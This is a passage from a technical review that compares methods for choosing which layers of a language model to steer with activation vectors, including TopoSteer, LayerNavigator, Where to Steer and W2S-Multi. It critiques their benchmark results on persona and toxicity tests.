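There is also reason to think a long tree is a bad sign. Moving every point by the same amount leaves the tree unchanged, so the score doesn't depend on the average difference, which is the steering vector. A layer where the behaviour makes no average difference could still score highly if the individual pairs vary a lot. The separation between the groups affects the score only through the rescaling, which makes the tree shorter when the groups are further apart. One could compute a version of the score without this effect from the same activations,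 but Nguyen and colleagues leave comparing it with the original to future work.

A long tree can also mean that the examples form two clusters that differ in separate ways, so their average would represent neither. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' simulations, a split set of examples scored higher than a coherent one once the positive and negative groups were far enough apart. They recommend checking how much of the tree's length comes from its longest link, but they don't include this figure in their benchmark tables.

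The question format alone creates one such split. In each pair, one copy of the question ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and the matching answer is "Yes" for half of the questions. Each difference therefore includes the gap between the two words, added in half of the pairs and subtracted in the rest. In Llama-3-8B, this divided 700 differences into two clusters of 350 at all 32 layers.

The two signs cancel in the average, so this split doesn't harm the steering vector, but it can lower consistency. Suppose every pair has the same behaviour part and a Yes/No part that is twice as long and at right angles to it. Every pair's cosine with the steering vector is then $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45. A layer could therefore score low on consistency because it strongly represents the answer words.

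### Six personas and five models

Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods on six personas, including religion following, self-awareness and alliance building. For each persona, they used about 700 pairs to build the vectors and score the layers, and 100 other questions for testing. They steered one, two or three layers of each model, always with a multiplier of 1, and measured the probability of the answer that matches the persona.

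They also tested discriminability alone and a variant of TopoSteer that rescales every difference to length 1 before building the tree. The random baseline draws layers only from the middle third of the model, so it is closer to the usual advice to steer in the middle than to a blind guess. Averaged over the six personas and the three budgets, the matching answer's probability, in percent, was:

| Model | Unsteered | Random middle layers | Discriminability alone | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, unit length |
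|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 73.1 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 78.2 | 77.2 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 83.2 | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.5 | 84.8 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 62.5 | 59.1 | 64.9 | 62.3 | 76.4 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.0 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.6 | 83.5 |
| Average | 75.3 | 77.5 | 77.1 | 78.8 | 78.9 | 81.5 |

Nguyen and colleagues report that the unit-length variant of TopoSteer beats LayerNavigator in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and budget, ties in one and loses in four. The standard version wins in seven, ties in one and loses in seven.

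The unit-length variant discards the length of every difference, yet it does better than the version that keeps the lengths. This undermines the argument that extent matters, because length is the information LayerNavigator was supposed to be missing.

The unit-length variant even tends to reward the opposite of consistency. If $u_i$ are the rescaled differences and $m$ is their average, then

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\|u_i-u_j\|^2 = 2\left(1-\|m\|^2\right)$$

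and $\|m\|$ is also their average cosine with $m$. The more the pairs agree, the closer together the points lie and the shorter the tree usually is. It would be surprising if disagreement between examples made a layer better for steering with their average, so the variant's success needs another explanation.

Nearly all of its advantage comes from Qwen-3B, where it beats LayerNavigator by 7.5 points with one layer and by 13.5 with two or three. Without that model, the averages are 82.3 for LayerNavigator, 82.8 for the unit-length variant and 83.1 for the standard version. Random middle layers reach 81.2.

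### Why the last layers won in Qwen-3B

Qwen-3B has 36 layers, numbered from 0 to 35. When choosing a single layer, the unit-length variant picked layer 35 for all six personas. Across budgets of one, two and three layers, it picked exactly the last layers of the model in 15 of 18 cases. Always steering at the last layers would have given almost the same choices without any scoring. Comparison with the random baseline couldn't show this because the baseline never draws from the last third of the model.

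No later layers act on a vector added at layer 35, so it shifts the balance between "Yes" and "No" by roughly the same amount on every question. It can correct a general preference for one of the two words, but it can't help the model identify which answer fits the persona.

Suppose a model leans towards "No", giving the matching answer a probability of 50 percent when that answer is "Yes" and 90 percent when it is "No", for an average of 70 percent. Multiplying the odds of "Yes" by 3 on every question makes both probabilities 75 percent. The average rises by 5 points, even though the model is no better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

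Reporting scores separately for questions whose matching answer is "Yes" and those whose matching answer is "No" would show whether this happened in Qwen-3B. LayerNavigator's results there may also reflect a general shift towards one word. When it steered layers 21 to 23 for conscientiousness, the probability fell from 69.4 to 51.6 percent, close to the 50 percent that a model would score on a balanced test by giving the same answer to every question.

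Both methods made the model's text less fluent. With three steered layers in Qwen-3B, average perplexity rose from 4.8 to 8.6 for the unit-length variant and to 9.7 for LayerNavigator. Steering random middle layers raised it only to 5.3.

### How much the choice was worth

For Qwen-7B, the choice of method hardly mattered. Every method at every budget, including random choice, scored between 85.0 and 86.1 percent, while the unsteered model scored 85.2. Three of the 15 comparisons therefore come from a model that steering barely affected, but the tally of wins gives them the same weight as the 13.5-point gaps in Qwen-3B.

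LayerNavigator beat random middle layers in 13 of the 15 combinations, by an average of 1.4 points. The standard version of TopoSteer beat them in 12 and the unit-length variant in 13. Ranking by discriminability alone beat them in only five, so consistency seems to account for much of LayerNavigator's advantage.

That result doesn't necessarily contradict the good results for $d'$. If most middle layers work well, a layer chosen by $d'$ can recover most of the best layer's gain and still do no better than a random middle layer. Similarly, Sadeghi and Becker found that choosing layers with probes worked only slightly better than always steering halfway through the model. Comparing $d'$ with a random choice of middle layer would show whether it does any better.

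The random scores also come from one draw for each persona and budget, so a single lucky or unlucky draw can skew the comparison. Averaging many draws, including some from the whole model, would give a more reliable baseline.

Nguyen and colleagues also searched for the best topological score for each model and persona. They tried many ways of measuring the shape of the activations, with up to seven definitions of distance and up to five steered layers. The best combination for each case matched or beat LayerNavigator in 29 of 30 cases, by 4.0 points on average. But they chose each combination using the test scores, and no single combination was best in every case. Because different scores lead to different layers, such a wide search is partly a layer sweep, and its results can't show that topology predicts the best layer in advance.

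### Adding a second and a third layer

In simultaneous steering, the researcher scores all the layers once, takes the highest-ranked ones and adds each layer's own vector in the same run. The layers' effects combine, but the ranking scores each layer separately, so it can't find layers that are mediocre alone but work well together. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar scores. In Qwen-3B, every set of two or three layers that LayerNavigator chose was a consecutive block between layers 21 and 26.

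Vectors from nearby layers also overlap, so adding two of them at full strength applies the shared part twice.

This may explain why adding a third layer sometimes did harm. For the self-improvement persona in Llama-3B, LayerNavigator raised the matching answer's probability from 71.0 percent to 76.0 with one layer and 82.0 with two. With three it fell to 64.2, below the unsteered model. Steering three layers for conscientiousness also lowered the same model's score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, by about 3 points, whichever method chose the layers. Dividing the strength by the number of layers would help show whether the harm comes from the third layer or from the greater total strength.

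The scores also describe only the unsteered model. Adding a vector at layer 10 changes the inputs to every later layer, so the layer that ranked second may no longer be a good second choice. In sequential steering, Nguyen and colleagues therefore add one layer at a time. After each addition, they run the examples through the steered model again, recompute the vectors and scores, and choose the next layer, so choosing three layers takes three rounds instead of one.

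Recomputing the vectors after steering a layer may change the rankings little. Layers before the steered one keep the same activations and scores. At later layers, both examples in a pair have received the same added vector. If those layers responded linearly, its effect would cancel when one example's activations were subtracted from the other's, leaving the vectors and rankings unchanged. Only the nonlinear part of their response can therefore change which layer is chosen. Recomputing also doesn't remove the overlap between vectors from nearby layers.

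The results fit this. Averaged over the ten combinations with two or three layers, sequential steering raised LayerNavigator's score by 0.1 points, but lowered the standard version of TopoSteer's by 0.4 and the unit-length variant's by 0.7. The extra computation therefore brought no clear benefit. The score for random choice changed by as much as 2.7 points in a single combination. The randomly chosen layers also differed between the two tests, which suggests that many of the smaller gaps between methods could be luck.

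### Eye movements as a guide

In *CogSteer*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) used data from human readers to narrow the choice of layer. For each layer of GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, they reduced the activation on every word to a single number and correlated these numbers with five eye-movement measures, such as how long readers looked at the word. The correlation was highest in the middle third of the layers, with a smaller peak in the last third. They took this as a sign that the middle layers combine grammar and meaning, and concluded that these layers are the best place to intervene.

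CogSteer uses eye movements only to narrow the candidates to the middle third of the layers, which many people would search anyway. It then tries each candidate on validation examples, so it still needs a sweep over about a third of the layers.

The main test compares tuning a small added module at one layer with tuning such modules at every layer. Tuning one layer gave a higher average score on the GLUE language tests in Llama 2 7B (80.5 against 78.7) and Mistral 7B (83.2 against 77.3), but a lower one in GPT-2 Large (75.8 against 77.1). Almost 60 percent of Mistral's gain comes from one test with two possible answers, where tuning every layer scored only 52.3 percent. That training probably failed, which would make tuning one layer look better than it is.

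For making text less toxic, Wang, Pan and colleagues report a 13.45 percent improvement over intervening at the last layer, which is usually a weak baseline. A fairer test of the eye-movement data would compare the middle third of layers with equally large groups just before and after it.

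## Whether each input needs its own layer

The selection methods covered so far choose one layer, or one set of layers, for a behaviour and use it on every prompt. Even the best layer can fail on many prompts. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), which tested four tasks in each of three models, steering at the best layer pushed 0 to 71 percent of examples the wrong way, and at least 25 percent in 11 of the 12 cases. A poor steering vector could also cause these failures, so they don't show that another layer would have worked better.

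### The best layer for each prompt

Gadgil and colleagues looked for each prompt's own best layer, using 13 sets of two-choice questions about traits such as narcissism or willingness to accept a new goal. They steered every prompt at every layer with the CAA vector and measured steerability, the slope of the model's preference for the matching answer against steering strength. If $m_\ell(\alpha)$ is the logit of that answer minus the logit of the other at strength $\alpha$, the slope over seven evenly spaced strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 is

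$$s_\ell = \frac{\sum_\alpha \alpha\, m_\ell(\alpha)}{\sum_\alpha \alpha^2} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_\alpha \alpha\, m_\ell(\alpha)$$

A slope of 1.5 means each unit of strength multiplies the odds of the matching answer by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. A negative slope means steering lowers those odds.

For each behaviour, the fixed layer used for comparison was the one with the highest average slope. This was usually layer 11 or 13 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and layer 21 or 31 of 40 in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Using each prompt's own best layer instead raised the average slope by 55 percent in Llama and 86 percent in Qwen. Each prompt's best layer was on average 3.8 layers from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen.

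These gains overstate what anyone could achieve in practice, because the best of 32 or 40 measurements will look good partly by chance. If all layers were equally good on average and each prompt's slopes varied independently around that average, a standard deviation of 27 percent of the average would make the best of 32 layers look 55 percent better than average. With 40 layers, a standard deviation of 40 percent would produce the 86 percent gain. Real layers aren't equally good, and neighbouring ones give similar results, so chance probably explains only part of the gains.

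Chance here refers to accidents of wording. Measuring the slope again for the same prompt gives nearly the same result, but rephrasing the question might change it. Finding the best layer this way also requires knowing which answer matches the behaviour.

The distances are consistent with a mixture of chance and a real preference for certain layers. In Llama, a layer picked at random would be about 8 layers from the fixed layer on average, so the best layers do cluster around the fixed layer.

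### Why the best layer can vary

In any model with nonlinear layers, the best layer can differ from one input to another. Gadgil and colleagues prove this with a small constructed model, but they argue that the behaviour must be a nonlinear function of the logits, since otherwise the layer just before the logits would always be best. That condition isn't necessary. If it were, the result wouldn't apply to their own steerability measure, which uses the difference between two logits, a linear function.

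For example, suppose that each activation is a single number, and that layer 2 replaces negative numbers with zero and produces the output. At layer 1, the positive example has an activation of 1 and the negative example has −3, so the steering vector, which is the difference between them, is 4. After layer 2, the activations are 1 and 0, so the vector is 1.

| Input's activation at layer 1 | Unsteered output | Steered at layer 1 | Steered at layer 2 |
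|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| −5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Steering at layer 1 works better for the first input because its vector is longer. It has no effect on the second, because the activation is still negative after steering and layer 2 turns it into zero. Some variation in the best layer between inputs is therefore unsurprising, but it is useful only if the best layer can be predicted from the prompt.

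### Predicting the layer from the prompt

Gadgil and colleagues propose a method, Where to Steer, that uses a small neural network to predict the best layer for each prompt. The network's input is 3,072 numbers that an OpenAI embedding model produces from the prompt. They train a separate network for each behaviour on 40 percent of the questions for that behaviour, labelled with the layers that worked best, and test it on another 50 percent.

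They combined the method with CAA and with Learn to Steer, which trains a network to produce a different steering vector for each prompt. The table gives the average steerability:

| Steering vector | Llama, fixed layer | Llama, predicted layer | Qwen, fixed layer | Qwen, predicted layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.259 | 1.502 | 1.493 | 1.675 |
| Learn to Steer | 2.098 | 2.363 | 1.888 | 2.071 |

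With CAA, predicting the layer for each prompt raised steerability by 19 percent in Llama and 12 percent in Qwen. Using the best layer in hindsight raised it roughly three times as much in Llama and seven times as much in Qwen. Changing the vector for each prompt helped more than changing the layer. Learn to Steer, which changes the vector, was 67 percent better than CAA in Llama and 26 percent better in Qwen at a fixed layer.

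The exact layer seems to matter little. A prompt's second- and third-best layers also beat the fixed layer on average. In one variant, Gadgil and colleagues relabelled each prompt with whichever of its three best layers was most often the best across the dataset. This reduced the choice of layers in Llama from about 24 to 15, yet steerability rose slightly, to 1.538. The network may have had too few examples to learn finer distinctions between layers, or few such distinctions may exist.

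Running the predictor adds less than half a second per prompt, but collecting the labels requires a sweep that takes 7 hours per behaviour for Llama and 11 for Qwen. Gadgil and colleagues count the same time for the fixed layer, which they chose from the same sweep. But choosing a fixed layer requires only a reliable average for each layer, which a much smaller set of questions might provide.

### Altered prompts, longer answers and a larger model

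The predictor also worked when the prompt or the system message (the instructions a model receives before the conversation) included a new sentence, such as "You subscribe to the moral philosophy of deontology" or its denial. With CAA, it beat the fixed layer by 14 to 47 percent in Llama and 12 to 29 percent in Qwen, without retraining. The questions still came from the same datasets, so this doesn't show that the predictor would work on new topics.

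For longer answers, Gadgil and colleagues used TruthfulQA and a set of safety questions. The main score compares the total log-probability the model gives to a good and a bad answer from the dataset, so it doesn't grade what the model writes. On the safety questions, predicting the layer for CAA raised steerability from −0.045 to 0.857 in Llama and from 5.044 to 5.982 in Qwen. In Llama, the fixed layer was slightly harmful on average even though it had come first in the sweep. With predicted layers, steering still helped on only 56 percent of prompts.

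The truthfulness results for CAA are unreliable, because the paper reports identical averages for both models (0.715 with a fixed layer and 0.830 with a predicted one). One pair is probably a copying error. With Learn to Steer, predicting the layer raised truthfulness from 0.886 to 3.175 in Llama but lowered it slightly in Qwen, from 2.722 to 2.575. GPT-5.5 also rated the steered models' own replies, which scored as well as unsteered ones on fluency and coherence, but it didn't rate their truthfulness or safety.

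The largest gain on multiple-choice questions was in Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers. Predicting the layer for CAA raised steerability from 0.229 to 0.985 and the share of prompts that moved in the right direction from 52 to 78 percent. With Learn to Steer, steerability rose only from 0.873 to 0.982.

The 52 percent figure suggests another explanation for the gain. If a vector simply made answer A more likely, it would help on about half of the prompts and harm the rest, assuming A is the matching answer half of the time. A predictor could then do well by choosing a layer where steering favours A when A is the matching answer, and one where it favours B otherwise. It would be predicting the matching answer rather than where the model represents the behaviour. Gadgil and colleagues didn't test for this.

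### Predicting the layer or predicting the answer

In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono tested whether each input needs its own layers. They steered three layers at a time in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, using Yes/No questions about six personas. They tried all 4,960 possible three-layer sets on every test question.

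W2S-Multi ranks the layers for each prompt. It reduces an embedding of the prompt to 25 numbers, and a small network turns these into a score for each layer. Where to Steer trains only on which layer was best, whereas W2S-Multi trains on the effect of steering each of the 32 layers on its own. Measuring these effects for 200 training questions takes 6,400 steered passes through the model.

As a control, they chose just two sets of three layers from the training questions, one for questions where the matching answer is "Yes" and one for "No". A simple classifier predicts the matching answer from the same 25 numbers, and this prediction decides which set to use. The table gives the average rise in the matching answer's probability, in percentage points. It leaves out questions where that probability was already at least 99 percent:

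| How the three layers are chosen | Llama | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNavigator, same layers for every prompt | 20.1 | 0.6 |
| Best fixed set on the training questions | 25.4 | 15.9 |
| Two fixed sets, chosen by predicted answer | 30.1 | 20.8 |
| W2S-Multi, ranked for each prompt | 30.3 | 15.3 |
| Best set for each prompt, found with the correct answer | 32.5 | 21.7 |

The best set for each prompt does about 6 to 7 points better than one fixed set, but two fixed sets recover most of that difference. In Llama, two fixed sets do as well as a separate ranking for every prompt, and in Aya they do much better. W2S-Multi doesn't beat the single best fixed set in Aya, although it is slightly ahead when the average includes a second group of tests with weaker steering.

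The two-set method used far more computation than W2S-Multi, because choosing the sets took 992,000 steered passes, compared with W2S-Multi's 6,400. When Nelwan and Wicaksono limited the two-set method to 6,400 passes, it still won all 12 comparisons in Aya but lost 8 of 12 in Llama. Ranking layers for each prompt can therefore work better in some models when computation is limited.

They also argue that the best layers for a prompt depend on more than its answer. When they steered each question with the layers that were best for a different question with the same answer, the average rise was 1.8 to 9.8 points smaller, depending on the model and persona. However, each question's own layers had been chosen by searching every possible set on that same question, so no other set could have done better. A fairer test would choose the layers on one wording of a question and try them on a paraphrase.

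Using another question's layers weakens steering much more when the two questions have different answers. For the persona that wants to maximise its impact on the world, steering Llama with each question's own best layers raised the probability by 33 points. Layers from another question with the same answer raised it by 30 points, and layers from a question with the opposite answer raised it by 13.

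In these tests the answer is easy to predict from the prompt. Someone who wants to create allies would say "No" to "I hate helping others", for example. The classifier was wrong in only 3.4 percent of test cases, so its predictions could have been used as the answers without any steering. With three layers chosen by W2S-Multi, steered Llama gave the matching answer an average probability of 94 percent, and steered Aya gave it 90 percent. Steering is more useful when nobody can write down the desired answer in advance, but this kind of prediction may not be available in those cases.

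The benefit was also smaller in a test on written explanations, in which another language model judged how far each explanation endorsed the persona. Steering increased endorsement in both models, but in Llama, W2S-Multi and LayerNavigator did not differ significantly, despite the 10-point gap in the table.

### Choosing how many layers to steer

W2S-Multi can also vary the number of layers. It steers the highest-ranked layer, then the top two, and so on, each time measuring the rise $\lambda_K$ in the probability of the predicted answer. It stops when

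$$\lambda_K - \lambda_{K-1} < 0.001$$

or when the model stops giving most of its earlier probability to "Yes" and "No", a sign that its output is breaking down. It then uses the number of layers with the largest rise. The limit is five layers if the unsteered model already favours the predicted answer and three if it doesn't.

On average, this used 2.6 layers in Llama and 1.8 in Aya, and kept nearly all of the gain from always steering three layers. It added 76 milliseconds per prompt in Llama, about 2 percent of the time needed to write a 200-token reply. Nelwan and Wicaksono found that it also made Llama's text more fluent, cutting the average rise in perplexity from 9.4 to 5.6. Almost all of that improvement came from one persona, the desire to create allies, for which steering also raised the matching answer's probability by less (10.6 points instead of 15.9). For the other five personas,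 using fewer layers didn't improve fluency.

Gadgil and colleagues tried a simpler extension of Where to Steer, steering at the two or three layers that their predictor ranked highest. On multiple-choice questions, using two layers raised CAA's steerability to 1.746 in Llama and 2.094 in Qwen, and adding a third lowered it slightly. With Learn to Steer, adding a second layer cut steerability almost in half. They didn't compare these results with those from steering at two fixed layers, so the gains for CAA may come from adding a second vector rather than from choosing layers for each prompt.

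### Trained selection against scores that need no training

W2S-Multi needs labelled questions and trial steering at every layer. TopoSteer needs neither, because it scores layers from the examples used to build the steering vector. Nguyen and colleagues compared the two on six personas, averaging over one, two and three steered layers. The first two columns give the matching answer's probability in percent, and the last two give the running time for all six personas in minutes:

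| Model | TopoSteer | W2S-Multi | TopoSteer, time | W2S-Multi, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 78.2 | 78.1 | 7.7 | 14.9 |
| Llama-8B | 84.5 | 85.8 | 10.7 | 27.4 |
| Qwen-3B | 62.3 | 68.6 | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.9 | 89.0 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 83.6 | 84.8 | 15.9 | 23.6 |
| Average | 78.90 | 81.25 | 8.4 | 15.9 |

W2S-Multi was 2.35 points better on average but took almost twice as long. It also made the text slightly less fluent, with an average perplexity of 14.53 compared with 13.78. The extra seven or eight minutes are unlikely to matter to most people, so the need for labelled questions is the more serious drawback.

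This comparison used the standard version of TopoSteer. The unit-length variant had averaged 81.5 percent on the same personas and numbers of layers, so the trained method, W2S-Multi, didn't beat the best training-free score. But the variant's average was high because of Qwen-3B, where it nearly always chose the last layers. Without that model, W2S-Multi averages 84.4 percent, standard TopoSteer 83.1 and the variant 82.8.

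The best evidence for choosing layers separately for each prompt comes from Qwen-7B. It scored 85.2 percent without steering, between 85.0 and 86.8 percent with the methods that used the same layers for all prompts, and 89.0 percent with W2S-Multi. But these are again Yes/No questions about personas, so switching between two fixed sets of layers based on the predicted answer might have worked just as well. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this.

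### Keeping the layers and changing the strength

Some prompts need no steering. When Nelwan and Wicaksono steered every prompt at the five layers with the best average effects, they turned 249 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected only 228, out of 2,400 test cases. Much of W2S-Multi's advantage over fixed sets of layers on the full test came from leaving correct answers unchanged. An alternative is to use the same layers for every prompt and reduce the steering strength where steering isn't needed.

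Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, do this separately for every token. At each steered layer, they train a linear classifier to distinguish text that needs steering, such as toxic sentences, from ordinary text. It needs only 32 examples of each. For a steering vector $v_\ell$ with overall strength $\lambda$, the new activation is

$$\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell + \lambda\, g_\ell(h_\ell)\, v_\ell, \qquad g_\ell(h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_\ell \cdot h + b_\ell)}}$$

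Here $\theta_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are the classifier's weights, and $g_\ell$ is its estimate of the probability that the activation comes from toxic text. If the estimate is 0.9 at layer 10 and 0.1 at layer 20, the token gets 90 percent of full strength at layer 10 and 10 percent at layer 20. The effective set of layers can therefore change from token to token without a separate predictor.

The table gives the percentage of toxicity in the models' replies to prompts designed to provoke it. Each method used the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5 percent or lowering the MMLU score by more than 3 percent. Conditional activation steering (CAST), an earlier method, only switches steering on or off for each input.

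| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAA | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| CAA with scaled strength | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

Scaling the strength reduced toxicity further in all three models. Reducing toxicity is a more natural use of adaptation than the persona tests, because a classifier can recognise toxic text without knowing what the model should write instead. The comparison doesn't show whether the benefit comes from varying the strength between layers or only between tokens. An experiment that gave each token the same scaled strength at every layer would distinguish between these explanations.

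Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also steered a model away from bananas, as a harmless substitute for toxic content. Given the start of a story about an old man in a forest, the model began writing about computer code under ordinary CAA but continued the story under the scaled version. Given a prompt about a monkey that loves bananas, the model under scaled CAA avoided bananas but wrote a garbled passage about numbers and text files.

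The method depends on accurate classifiers. If a classifier can't separate the two kinds of text, its estimate stays near 0.5 and every token gets about half of the full steering strength. In the banana test, the researchers therefore steered only the layers where the classifier was more than 75 percent accurate, so the choice of layers was again fixed, this time by classifier accuracy.
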